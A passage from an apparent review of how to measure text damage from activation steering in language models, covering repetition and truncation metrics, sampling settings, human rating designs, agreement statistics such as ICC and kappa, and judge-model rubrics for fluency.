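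The fairer baseline is again an unsteered model instructed to show the trait, in this case to write about carrots. If the steered outputs are more similar than the baseline outputs, the extra similarity is more likely to be damage. Removing outputs that fail a check for internal loops before averaging would narrow down the cause further.

### Repetition collapse and truncation collapse

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines when steered text breaks down completely. It tests Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in open-ended writing, using contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers with a difference-of-means vector built from matched pairs of examples. The paper divides the failures into repetition collapse, in which the output loops, and truncation collapse, in which it breaks off, and sets a numerical criterion for each.

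Across seven behaviours relevant to alignment, the text could collapse abruptly. The risk depended on the behaviour and on whether the model was steered toward or away from it, so a steering strength that is safe for one behaviour or direction may not be safe for another.

Raj (2026) reports a similarly uneven pattern in *How Far Can You Steer?*, which applies CAA to four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. Of 288 steered test cases, 12 still had not ended at the cap of 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 and involved only two combinations of behaviour and direction. An average over all the test cases would make this look like a rare failure spread across models.

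The measured rate of collapse depends on the rule, as the carrot loop shows. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* flags an output if it has at least eight 4-grams and at least half of them are repeats. The loop has 12 word-level 4-grams, and 75% are repeats, so this rule catches it. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which steers command-line agents, uses a judge model to look for any phrase that occurs at least three times with almost the same wording. This also catches the loop. But Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, require a span of at least four tokens to occur at least five times in a row and cover at least 60 tokens, and the carrot loop is too short to qualify. Their rule suits the outputs they study, which run up to 3,000 tokens, but it cannot flag a 50-token summary.

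*Agent MechSuits* counts an output as truncated only if it ends mid-sentence and no later step contains a complete sentence. A short or self-contradictory answer doesn't count as truncated if its last sentence is complete. An output that reaches the token cap also ends mid-sentence, so researchers need to record whether the model stopped by itself or the program cut it off.

The ICML paper also found that steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the intended effect. One likely reason is that the model continues in the style of what it has already written, so the trait persists without further steering. Chen and Wang's results suggest that timing matters, because even an unsteered model has trouble leaving a loop.

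Their explanation involves top-p sampling, a common setting that keeps just enough of the most probable next tokens to reach a total probability of p. If p is above one half and the loop's next token has a probability of at least p, that token is the only one left, so the loop has no exit at that position. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times and gave them to eleven unsteered models. With p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, had no exit at any position during the last ten repetitions. When they sampled from all tokens, every passage had an exit. Switching steering off after a loop has taken hold would therefore often be too late, and early-only steering probably helps by preventing loops from starting.

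A model may stay in a repetition loop for a long time even if it has a small chance of leaving. If it completes each further copy of a phrase with probability 0.99, the chance that it completes another 100 copies is still 37%. In 360 attempts at structured outputs such as tables and lists, Llama 3.1 8B looped to the 3,000-token limit 54 times with its default settings, and 40 times with top-p switched off and the same temperature.

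Sampling settings therefore affect how much repetition is measured. Macocco and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.6, which excludes every alternative once a looping token's probability reaches 0.6. The same steered model could repeat itself less at p = 0.9, so a fair comparison of two steering methods requires the same settings for both.

### Steered summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) measured repetition in summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They generated the summaries by steering thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The steering targets were topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading level. The table gives average distinct-2 at several steering strengths for a sample of 250 summaries. Negative strengths steer in the opposite direction.

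| Steering strength | −5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The largest drops come between strengths of 1 and 2 in both directions. Even at a strength of 5, the average distinct-2 of 0.44 is well above the value of about 0.05 for a 100-word output that repeats a five-word phrase throughout. Many of the summaries at that strength must therefore have been short, scrambled or only partly looped. The average doesn't show which, so a count of looping outputs would be useful.

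As in the ICML paper, the damage depended on the trait as well as the strength. On Llama 8B, toxicity steering degraded summaries sharply above a strength of 1, while sentiment steering did milder damage, and only at higher strengths. Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which the toxicity vector has to overcome. Their examples suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because a 1-billion-parameter model also fell into loops when steered away from toxicity, which does not oppose safety training. At a strength of 5 it repeated one swear word, and at −5 it repeated "and and thoughtful and and".

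Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. In the first, the model invents facts that suit the trait, such as a happy event that is not in the article. In the second, which appears only at higher steering strengths, it loops over words associated with the trait. A false but fluent summary can contain as many different word pairs as an accurate one, so a good distinct-2 score does not rule out the first stage.

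Comparing n-grams of different lengths can help show what kind of repetition occurred. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity and tested it on general instructions. Distinct-2 fell from 0.91 without steering to 0.62 with full steering, so the share of repeated pairs rose from 9% to 38%. The repeated 3-gram rate rose only from 0.01 to 0.12. In an exact loop the two shares would be almost equal, as they are in the carrot loop (79% and 77%). If both figures describe repetition within single outputs, most of the change came from reusing short phrases, and only a minority of outputs contained full loops.

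The same experiment also tested intermediate steering strengths. At 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 is full steering, distinct-2 averaged 0.85, 0.78 and 0.66. Average repetition therefore increased gradually, although individual outputs may still have broken down suddenly.

### Steered conversations

Repetition can also build up over several turns even if no single reply loops. Herbster and colleagues measure this in two ways. The sentence reuse rate is the share of sentences in a reply whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any sentence from an earlier turn, so it can detect a comforting sentence repeated in slightly different words. The cross-turn 4-gram rate is the share of distinct 4-grams in the current reply that appeared in an earlier turn. A phrase that loops within the current reply adds few distinct 4-grams, so this rate has to be paired with a measure of repetition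 within replies.

Both measures tend to rise as a conversation goes on, because each turn adds text that later sentences might match. Herbster and colleagues therefore plot unsteered conversations next to the steered ones.

One study compared three steering methods on Llama 3.3 70B, using 20 five-turn conversations about honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations about compassion. One method adds the same vector to every token. The other two change a token's activation only if it falls on the wrong side of a boundary between replies that show the trait and replies that lack it. One of these moves the activation to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the boundary, so activations close to the boundary move very little.

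In both tests, adding the vector to every token caused the most repetition, the fixed target caused less, and reflection caused the least. In the honesty test, reflection's repetition rates stayed close to those of an unsteered model instructed to be honest. All three methods had coherence scores close to that model's, so the difference between them appeared only in the repetition measures. In the longer compassion test, adding the vector to every token also lowered coherence.

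### Length and the end of the output

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, even in fluent text, because common words recur. The two sentences of the carrot prose have ratios of 0.78 and 0.67 when scored separately, but 0.58 together. A steering method that shortens replies can therefore appear to increase variety. For example, a 60-word steered reply with a ratio of 0.72 seems more varied than a 200-word unsteered reply with a ratio of 0.55. But if the first 60 words of the unsteered reply have a ratio of 0.78, steering has slightly reduced variety.

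Cutting both texts to the same number of words makes the ratios comparable, but it can also remove a loop that starts late. The token limit has a similar effect. For example, suppose a reply has 60 good words, all of whose word pairs are different, and then repeats a loop of five new words. Its distinct-2 is 0.13 if it is stopped at 500 words, 0.66 at 100 words, and a perfect 1.0 at 60 words, before the loop begins.

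Researchers can compute the type-token ratio in a moving window of, say, 50 words and report the lowest value as well as the average. Every score then comes from the same number of words, so long and short replies are comparable, and the lowest value can reveal repetition confined to one part of a reply. A 300-word reply with 140 different words has an overall ratio of 0.47, which looks unremarkable, but if its last 50 words repeat one five-word phrase, the last window has a ratio of 0.10. The window has to be longer than the repeated passage, because an 80-word paragraph that keeps recurring can look normal in every 50-word window.

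Repetition measures cannot detect a loop that would have started after the token limit. Macocco and colleagues generated at most 100 tokens per output, then checked outputs of 300 tokens and found negligible relative changes in their measures. This supports the shorter limit for their models and prompts, but it provides little evidence about replies of several thousand tokens, where Chen and Wang found loops that ran to the 3,000-token limit. Tests for long-form use need a limit close to the length users will request, and the results should include the share of outputs that reached it.

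Stopping too early, the opposite failure to looping, improves every repetition score. A reply that breaks off after "I think that" has a type-token ratio of 1.00. The rule in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* never flags an output with fewer than eight 4-grams (fewer than 11 tokens) but still counts it in the total. If 20 of 100 outputs loop, and stronger steering makes 15 of those 20 stop after six words, the reported rate of repetition collapse falls from 20% to 5%, although 20 outputs are still broken. Reporting output lengths and the share of unfinished endings would show the change.

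### Purposeful repetition and the unsteered baseline

Good text sometimes has to repeat itself, as in song refrains, recurring table labels, and mathematical derivations that use the same expression line after line. Chen and Wang tested two penalties that make a model less likely to repeat passages it has already written. When users asked for word-for-word repetition, the models completed more than 90% of requests without the penalties and about 10% with either of them. A repetition score has the same flaw and would mark the correct answers as damaged.

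The steered trait can increase repetition too. Braun and colleagues found that steering and prompting toward simpler language led to more repeated words because the vocabulary was smaller. So for a reading-level vector, part of the fall in distinct-2 is intended.

An unsteered baseline on the same prompts helps to separate these causes. With default settings and no steering, Llama 3.1 8B looped in 7% of Chen and Wang's prose tasks and 16% of their structured ones, while Qwen3 4B looped in 0% and 21%. If a steered Qwen3 4B looped in 22% of both, the steering would have added very little looping on the structured tasks but done serious damage on prose.

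*Right Token, Right Time* also includes an unsteered model prompted to show the trait. When prompted to write less toxically, this model had a distinct-2 of 0.89, compared with 0.91 for the plain model and 0.62 for full steering. Less toxic writing evidently did not require so much repetition, so most of the drop in distinct-2 under full steering was damage from steering.

### Other languages

A program must split text into words before it can count them. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would count "好的好的好的好的" ("okay" four times) as a single word and give it a type-token ratio of 1.00. Counting characters instead gives 2 distinct characters out of 8, a ratio of 0.25.

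Braun and colleagues also compute distinct-2 for pairs of characters, which they consider useful for text without clear word boundaries, although all their data is in English. In their summaries, the word-pair score was more sensitive to moderate steering. The character-pair score also depends heavily on text length when the alphabet is small. Twenty-six letters and a space can form only 729 different pairs, so a 3,000-character text written with them cannot score above 0.24.

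Prose in languages with many word endings, such as Finnish, tends to have a higher type-token ratio than English prose with the same content, because each form of a word counts as a different word. In Finnish, "carrot" can be *porkkana*, *porkkanan* or *porkkanaa*, depending on its role in the sentence. The effect is milder in English, where merging "carrot" and "carrots" would lower the ratio of the carrot loop from 0.20 to 0.13. A cutoff chosen on English outputs could miss loops in Finnish, so each language needs its own unsteered baseline.

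## Ratings by people

Readers can tell scrambled words from good prose and a deliberate refrain from a repetitive loop. Perplexity and repetition counts often don't capture these differences, so researchers use human ratings to check the automatic measures. But ratings also depend on the question asked, what else the raters can see, and how many texts and raters the study includes.

### Designing a rating study

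A rater can give each text an absolute score, such as 1 to 5 for fluency, or compare two texts and pick the more fluent one. Comparisons are better for detecting small differences, because someone who would give both texts a 4 may still prefer one. They also avoid differences in how raters use the scale, where one person's 3 is another's 4. But a rater can prefer one of two incoherent texts, so checking that outputs meet a minimum quality requires absolute scores. The number of pairs also grows quickly. With eight steering strengths, each prompt requires 28 comparisons but only eight absolute scores.

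Forcing raters to choose between equally good texts adds random votes, which pull the result toward 50%. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), which compares Norwegian language models, let its raters declare a tie. The raters were five students, all native speakers, who were told to ignore accuracy, completeness, creativity and length. Each first rated ten practice examples, and the group then met to discuss its disagreements.

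Raters need to see the prompt to judge relevance, but it can distort their judgment of fluency. In the earlier example of the user whose dog died, one reply is a well-written message about an operation. A rater who sees the user's message may mark that reply down for fluency because it is absurd in context, even though nothing in the reply itself justifies a lower score. Knowing the steering method or strength can also bias raters, so a blinded study hides both and shuffles the texts.

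Anchors are the descriptions attached to points on a scale, and they help only if they are consistent with the rest of the instructions. *Through the LENS* (2026), a paper on steering models that process both images and text, defines a fluency score of 0 as unreadable, 1 as understandable and 2 as fluently readable. The description of 1 includes text that is "incomplete", but under a separate note, raters should not automatically mark text down for being cut off. One careful rater could therefore give a fluent but unfinished text a 1, and another could give it a 2.

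### Measuring agreement

For numerical scores, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts:

ICC for one rater = T / (T + R + E)

Here T is the variance between texts, R is the variance between lenient and strict raters, and E is all remaining variance, such as one person's dislike of one text. With T = 1, R = 0.5 and E = 1, the ICC is 0.40. Averaging the scores of ten raters divides R and E by ten, which raises the ICC to 1 / 1.15, or 0.87, even though the individual raters agree no better than before.

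This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency. It leaves out R and would be 0.50 for a single rater in the example. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a higher consistency value shows that raters differ systematically. These differences cancel out when the same people rate every steering strength, but they matter for a fixed quality gate, where texts scored by a strict rater would fail more often.

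Koo and Li's guideline, as summarised in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, classes an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. Under the guideline, researchers should also report which version of the ICC they used, its confidence interval, and whether it applies to one rater or an average of several.

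The ICC also depends on how much the texts differ. In *ContextBench* (2025), five people rated the fluency of 80 rewritten passages, and their ratings covered the full scale from 0 to 5. The ICC for their average rating was 0.95, which implies about 0.79 for a single rater. Their ICC would probably have been lower on 80 mildly damaged texts, because T would have been smaller.

For categories, such as "fluent" and "damaged", researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

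kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 replies fluent, and they agree on 86 replies. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.56. On an ordered scale, a weighted kappa counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

Kappa can fall to near zero when almost every text gets the same label, even if raters nearly always agree. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two authors labelled 100 outputs and agreed on the sentiment of 98%, but kappa was near zero. For example, if two raters each mark one reply out of 100 as damaged, but choose different replies, they agree on 98%. Chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is −0.01. Gwet's AC, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.98 for the same ratings. Both values are correct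 by their own definitions, but the high one could mislead someone studying damage, because the raters don't agree on any damaged reply.

### Six emotions at eight strengths

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues tested how readers perceive emotion in steered text. They steered a Llama 3 model toward anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, using 19 prompts that included requests for a fairy tale and a comparison of coffee and tea.

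The researchers recruited native English speakers online and tested whether they could recognise emotions in text. The final sample had 190 people, ten for each prompt. Each person rated 48 texts in random order on seven scales from 0 to 7, six for emotions and one for comprehensibility. The table gives average comprehensibility for three of the emotions, and its last row gives perceived disgust when the model was steered toward disgust.

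| Steering strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger: comprehensibility | 5.91 | 5.90 | 5.79 | 5.66 | 5.58 | 5.16 | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| Fear: comprehensibility | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.84 | 5.69 | 5.43 | 5.22 | 4.90 | 4.11 |
| Disgust: comprehensibility | 5.83 | 5.86 | 5.87 | 5.70 | 4.97 | 4.66 | 3.47 | 2.77 |
| Disgust: perceived disgust | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 | 4.86 |

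The first column gives a rough idea of the noise. At a strength of 0, the text for a given prompt was the same for every emotion, so each person rated it six times, but the three averages range from 5.79 to 5.91, a difference of 0.12. Between strengths of 0 and 0.15, comprehensibility falls by 0.25 for anger, 0.13 for disgust and 0.10 for fear, so only the drop for anger is clearly larger than this difference. Above 0.15, comprehensibility falls further, most quickly for disgust.

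Diallo and colleagues conclude that steering strengths of about 0.15 amplify emotions while preserving comprehensibility. But at 0.15, perceived disgust is only 1.98 out of 7. Raising the strength to 0.25 increases perceived disgust to 4.54 and lowers comprehensibility by about one point. Raising it again to 0.35 adds only 0.32 points of disgust and lowers comprehensibility by another 1.89 points. Someone who needs clearly disgusted text might reasonably choose 0.25.

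The ratings may understate the damage because each person read 48 answers to the same prompt. After reading many summaries of *The Lord of the Rings*, a person can fill in the gaps in a garbled one. Comprehensibility is also a lenient standard for language quality, since a sentence like "I so sorry for you dog" is understandable but not fluent.

Diallo and colleagues report strong agreement between human and automatic ratings, with a mean correlation of 0.776 across emotions. The abstract describes these as quality ratings, but in the body of the paper they are ratings of emotion intensity. For each emotion, Diallo and colleagues averaged the human ratings at each of the eight strengths, did the same with an emotion classifier's scores, and correlated the two sets of averages. The correlations ranged from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust.

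For comprehensibility, they compare the human and automatic curves only visually and give no correlation. The curves begin to fall at about the same steering strength, which is useful evidence about the general trend but doesn't show that an automatic score can identify which individual texts people find hard to understand. Even a high correlation between the averages would not show this, because two curves that both fall as strength rises will correlate strongly even if the scores disagree about many individual texts. A separate problem is that the same model wrote and scored the texts.

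The reliability figures are also for emotion ratings. The abstract gives an ICC of 0.71 to 0.87, but this is for averages of ten raters and excludes surprise, which had an ICC of 0.28. For a single rater, the ICC ranges from 0.05 for surprise to 0.43 for disgust, which is poor by Koo and Li's standard. The paper gives no ICC for comprehensibility. The standard deviation of comprehensibility scores rose from 1.33 without steering to 2.33 at the highest strength of anger steering, so scores varied most where the text was most damaged. That variation comes from both the prompts and the raters.

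The instructions probably added to the disagreement. People were asked in a single sentence to select "the intensity of each emotion and the comprehensibility you would assign" to the text, with no definition of comprehensibility. Diallo and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have rated grammar and repetition while others marked down difficult ideas. The automatic scorer had a more precise instruction to rate clarity and logical coherence, so it may have measured something different from what people rated.

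### Rating fluency before the concept appears

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) designed their study to keep raters' opinions about the steered concept out of the fluency score. Their steering method, CCS, starts from a difference between averages and removes variation that the target concept shares with other concepts. They compared it with three other steering methods and an unsteered model on ten concepts, including fishing, dog training and islands. Twenty-three raters judged 296 outputs without knowing which method had produced each one.

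Each rater moved through three screens and could not go back:

1. The reply appears alone, and the rater scores its fluency.
2. The user's request appears, and the rater scores whether the reply is about the same topic.
3. The concept appears, and the rater scores how fully the reply includes it.

All three scales run from 0 to 2. The fluency screen defines 0 as incomprehensible or repetitive, 1 as containing noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 as fluent and almost perfect. Raters were told to ignore truth, usefulness, topic, formatting and completeness, and to lower the score for broken grammar, repeated phrases, garbled words and abrupt shifts. Before starting, they had to score two test items correctly, and a rule set in advance excluded anyone who failed either one. One item was a reply that repeated the same sentence three times, for which the correct fluency score was 0.

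People and a judge model ranked the five methods in the same order on a combined score, the harmonic mean of the three ratings. CCS scored 1.01 with both, and the next-best method scored 0.50 with people and 0.66 with the judge. This is good evidence for CCS overall but little evidence about fluency. The harmonic mean is close to zero when any one rating is, so the unsteered model ranks low for omitting a concept it was not steered to mention, however fluent its text is.

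People rated the unsteered reply as more fluent than the CCS reply for 33% of the requests. They rated replies from the three other steering methods as more fluent than the CCS reply for only 21 to 26% of the requests. CCS therefore reduces fluency, but it seems to do so no more than the other three methods do.

On the 94 outputs that more than one person rated, Gwet's AC2, the weighted form of the coefficient, was 0.780 for fluency, 0.796 for relevance to the request and 0.508 for the concept. Raters gave exactly the same fluency score 71.1% of the time. But 77% of all outputs received the top human score for fluency, so much of this agreement could come from healthy texts, as in the invented case with one damaged reply per rater.

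The judge was stricter than the human raters. It gave 175 of the 296 outputs a 1 for fluency, and people scored 0.33 points higher on average. Across individual outputs, the rank correlation between human and judge scores was only 0.194 for fluency, compared with 0.548 for each of the other two ratings. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low figure to people's leniency and to the many top scores, which leave little variation to correlate. Two details of the design probably lowered the correlation further. Only the human raters were told to ignore formatting, so the judge may have marked down lists and headings. Also, 202 of the 296 outputs had only one human rater, which makes the individual human scores noisy.

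### Preferences between pairs

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak et al., 2025) compared several ways of making a model express emotion: prompts with examples, two kinds of fine-tuning, and steering vectors added to either two layers or all layers. Five of the authors each judged 200 pairs of replies, with the two replies in each pair produced by different methods. They saw the prompt with each pair and chose which reply expressed the target emotion more strongly and which was more fluent.

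When people compared pairs of replies, prompting with examples won most often on emotion, and adding vectors to two layers came second. These results broadly matched those of a judge model, GPT-4o, but the margins between methods were smaller. GPT-4o's fluency scores were also fairly close, at 4.6 out of 5 for prompting with examples and 4.3 for adding vectors to two layers. Pairwise comparison is well suited to a gap of that size, but a win rate does not show whether the losing reply was slightly awkward or badly broken.

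Agreement between raters was about 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance. If raters chose the left and right replies about equally often, two raters agreed on roughly 80% of pairs. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report one figure for the whole study, so it is unclear whether raters agreed as well on fluency as on emotion.

In a further test, the raters compared replies from the same method at different intensities. They consistently judged replies produced with stronger vectors to be more emotional, so they could perceive the change in strength.

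### A blinded test of instruction following

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, steer a model to pay more attention to the user's instructions. At each token, their method, DIRECTER, weakens or cancels the steering if the steered model's choice would have been implausible without steering. They compare it with an unsteered model and with PASTA, an earlier method that reduces attention to everything except the instructions.

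Ten trained raters scored three replies to each of 50 prompts. The replies were in random order, with nothing to identify the method. Task success meant completing the main task, regardless of any formatting rules in the prompt.

| Method | Task success | Text quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84.0% | 4.36 |
| PASTA | 81.5% | 4.17 |
| DIRECTER | 85.9% | 4.36 |

Kang and Kim conclude that DIRECTER follows instructions better without sacrificing quality. The study supports this, but they give no confidence intervals or figures for agreement between raters. If the difference in quality between two methods had a standard deviation of 0.7 across prompts, the margin of error over 50 prompts would be about ±0.19. PASTA's loss of 0.19 would then be barely distinguishable from no loss, and DIRECTER's tie with the unsteered model could be consistent with a loss of the same size.

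The quality scale also combines several properties. Raters scored how "clear, coherent, fluent, and appropriate" each reply was, and the five points were labelled only with words such as "Fair" and "Good". PASTA's lower score could therefore reflect awkward sentences, contradictions or an unsuitable tone. Separate questions, as in the CCS study, would have distinguished these problems.

### When raters dislike the trait

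People may give a text a low quality score because they dislike what the steering was meant to produce. Xenos and colleagues found that raters gave lower scores to concepts that seemed out of place, such as fishing terms in a reply about something else, even when asked to rate only how fully the concept was present. The researchers therefore had to tell raters explicitly to ignore whether the concept belonged.

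Hiding the concept until after the fluency rating reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A rater who doesn't know that the target is fishing can still see fishing terms in a recipe, and raters are told to lower the score for abrupt shifts. *Through the LENS* gives less protection, because its raters see the concept and the text together and score both properties at once. In the emotion study, people rated disgust and comprehensibility on the same screen. Disgust had the lowest comprehensibility of the three emotions in the table, but the ratings don't separate damage to the text from raters' distaste for it.

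An unsteered baseline that shows the same trait is a better safeguard. For example, Banayeeanzade and colleagues pair a reply steered toward anger with one prompted to be angry. A reader's dislike of anger then affects the ratings of both replies, though not equally if one is much angrier. Their raters compared the replies in each pair on both emotion and fluency, so an analysis of fluency could be limited to pairs with about equally strong emotion.

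### Short excerpts and late collapse

People read slowly, so researchers often keep the texts short. The CCS human study capped replies at 128 tokens. In a separate test, Xenos and colleagues used a judge model instead of human raters to score 20-turn conversations with up to 300 tokens per reply. The table compares the first three turns with the last three for CCS and two other methods. One of these, CAA, adds a plain difference-of-means vector.

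| Method | At least somewhat fluent, early | At least somewhat fluent, late |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 98% | 83% |
| CAA | 65% | 13% |
| RepE | 39% | 6% |

CAA expressed the concept about as often at the end as at the start (50% and 51%), so the trait score would not have revealed its collapse, much of which came from repetition loops. A human study limited to the opening replies would have missed most of this damage and understated CCS's advantage.

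When a token limit cuts off a reply, it is fair to tell raters to ignore the missing ending, as both the CCS study and *Through the LENS* do. But raters may then also overlook replies that the model itself broke off early. Recording why each reply ended separates the two cases. For long replies, researchers could show raters the beginning and a later passage, which takes less time than reading everything and can still reveal repetition that starts late in the reply.

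### Authors as raters

Banayeeanzade and colleagues and *Steering Without Breaking* both used authors as raters. Authors know which method they hope will win, and they may recognise its style even without a label. Using five raters instead of two reduces the effect of one person's taste, but not the effect of an expectation they all share. High agreement doesn't rule out this bias, since people with the same expectation can make the same mistakes.

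The other studies used outside raters or trained annotators and checked them in different ways. Only the CCS study tested whether its raters could recognise damaged text. The emotion study screened its raters for how well they perceived emotion, which matters less for judging comprehensibility. Training can improve agreement, as with the practice examples for the Norwegian raters, but it may teach people to apply the researchers' definition of fluency instead of their own.

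### Samples too small to show mild or rare damage

Small samples can easily miss rare failures. In Raj's tests of steered models, about 4% of cases reached the token limit without ending. The table shows the chance that a sample would contain no broken text if 4% of a method's outputs were broken.

| Study | Texts per method or condition | Chance of no broken text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion study | 19 | 46% |
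| *Through the LENS* | 20 | 44% |
| DIRECTER | 50 | 13% |
| CCS | about 59 | 9% |

Adding raters does not make up for having few outputs. *Through the LENS* collected ten ratings for each of its 80 outputs, but it had only 20 outputs per method. The emotion study's power analysis, which estimates the sample needed to detect an effect, found that 190 people were enough to detect a small effect. The analysis covered variation between people, but each combination of emotion and strength had only one text for each of the 19 prompts.

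The best way to divide a fixed number of ratings among texts depends on their purpose. Suppose a study collects 500 ratings of one method, the variance between texts is 1, and each rating has independent noise with variance 1.5. With ten ratings for each of 50 texts, the standard error of the method's average is 0.15. With two ratings for each of 250 texts, it is 0.08. It is therefore better to rate many texts a few times each when comparing methods, as in the CCS study, and to collect more ratings per text when checking an automatic measure text by text.

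A coarse scale can hide mild damage even in a large sample. In the CCS study, the top score of 2 meant "fluent and almost perfect", so a flawless reply and a slightly awkward one could both get a 2. Paired comparisons with unsteered text could reveal that difference, but absolute scores would still be needed to tell whether the steered text was good enough to use.

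## Language models as judges of fluency and coherence

People can rate a few hundred steered outputs in a study, but comparing many methods, traits and strengths can take hundreds of thousands of ratings, so researchers often use a judge model instead. Many adapt the rubrics in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods that covers 500 concepts. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generated replies to 10 instructions at 14 steering strengths and collected three scores per reply. The total is 210,000 scores for one method at one layer of one model. *MAxBench* (2026) uses the same three scores, with the newer Qwen-3.6-27B as its judge.

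### One judgment from start to finish

Wu and colleagues print some of their outputs with the judge's scores. In one example, they asked a model to explain natural selection while steering it toward positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. The reply opens with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and then praises the enthusiasm of everyone involved.

The reply stops at the 128-token limit. A program then pastes it into a prompt for the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The fluency prompt includes the reply but not the question or the target concept, with instructions to ignore completeness, relevance, informativeness and coherence with any broader context. The judge first describes any problems it finds, such as unnatural phrasing, grammatical errors or repetitive structures, and then writes a rating from 0 to 2 in a fixed format so that the program can find the number. Xenos and colleagues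 later gave their human raters the same scale.

The reply about natural selection got a 2 for fluency. That score is correct under this rubric because the sentences are well formed, even though the reply makes no sense as an explanation of evolution. Two other prompts, one containing the question and one containing the concept, produced a 1 for relevance and a 1 for the concept. Wu and colleagues also tried rating all three with a single prompt, but the judge's score usually didn't reflect a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction.

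Showing the judge more context can change the fluency score. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) steered models away from toxic language and had them complete unfinished sentences in at most 20 tokens. A completion such as "of them before the doors closed" looks broken by itself, so they also showed the judge the start of the sentence and instructed it not to rate that part.

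A judge model sometimes fails to return a score. Macocco and colleagues used OLMo2-32B as their judge, and its safety training often stopped it from scoring how well outputs followed toxic prompts. Scores are unlikely to be missing at random. Dropping the missing scores leaves an average that covers mainly the milder outputs, while counting them as zeros makes the judge's refusals look like damage to the text.

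A program can also read the judge's probabilities instead of its chosen rating. If the judge gives the rating 2 a probability of 0.7 and the rating 1 a probability of 0.3, the expected score is 1.7. This score distinguishes a borderline reply from one the judge rates 2 with near certainty. The method works best when the rating comes at the start of the judge's answer, because after a written explanation the judge usually gives one rating nearly all the probability.

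### Explanation first or score first

The judge can base its rating on the faults listed in its explanation only if it writes the explanation first.

Wu and colleagues found that asking the judge for an explanation first worked significantly better than asking for scores directly. Macocco and colleagues adapted the same prompts, but found that scores agreed more closely with human ratings when the judge gave the score first. Neither paper gives figures for the difference. The judges were different models, so both results may be right. Researchers who change the judge would need to test the order again.

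The prompt's wording may also affect the scores. The fluency prompt tells the judge to note unnatural phrasing, awkward transitions, errors and repetition, but not strengths. A judge that looks for faults first will probably find some in most texts, and a single awkward phrase is enough to justify a 1.

Putting the score first is also cheaper. Macocco and colleagues needed about 10 generated tokens per judgment instead of about 150. At the $0.60 per million generated tokens that Wu and colleagues paid for GPT-4o-mini, the generated text for 210,000 judgments would cost about $19 with explanations and $1.26 without them. The saving is small at that price but grows with a larger judge. Explanations still have some value, because a researcher can read them to find out why a score is low.

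### Small changes in wording

*Steering Without Breaking* uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means "partially fluent", with some grammatical sentences that are awkward or repetitive. A reply that repeats one correct sentence could therefore score a 3, while the AxBench rubric lists repetition as a reason for a 0. The 1-to-5 rubric also gives a 1 to empty and near-empty outputs, such as when a model stops immediately. The AxBench rubric has no rule for these outputs.

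The two scales also differ at the top. A 5 requires text that "reads like natural human-written text", so a correct but stiff reply could lose a point without containing an error.

Coherence rubrics often use a 0 to 100 scale, as in Chen and colleagues' (2025) work on persona vectors. Papers use the word "coherence" for several different instructions to the judge, and a paper's description of its scores may not match its prompt. Goyal and colleagues describe their three scores as incoherent, somewhat incoherent and coherent, but their prompt asks about fluency and tells the judge to disregard coherence with any broader context. A reader of the description alone would expect the self-contradictory advice to the grieving dog owner to lose points, but it could get full marks under the prompt.

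The choice of scale also affects how strict a quality gate is. *Steering Without Breaking* requires fluency to be at least 50% of the unsteered baseline, which is easier to meet on a scale that starts at 1 than on one that starts at 0. For example, if the baseline is 2.4 on a scale that starts at 1, the gate is 1.2, and a set of outputs would pass even if 80% were gibberish that scored 1 and the rest scored 2. Subtracting 1 from every score before calculating the percentage would raise the gate to 1.7 on the original scale.

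### When the trait affects the quality score

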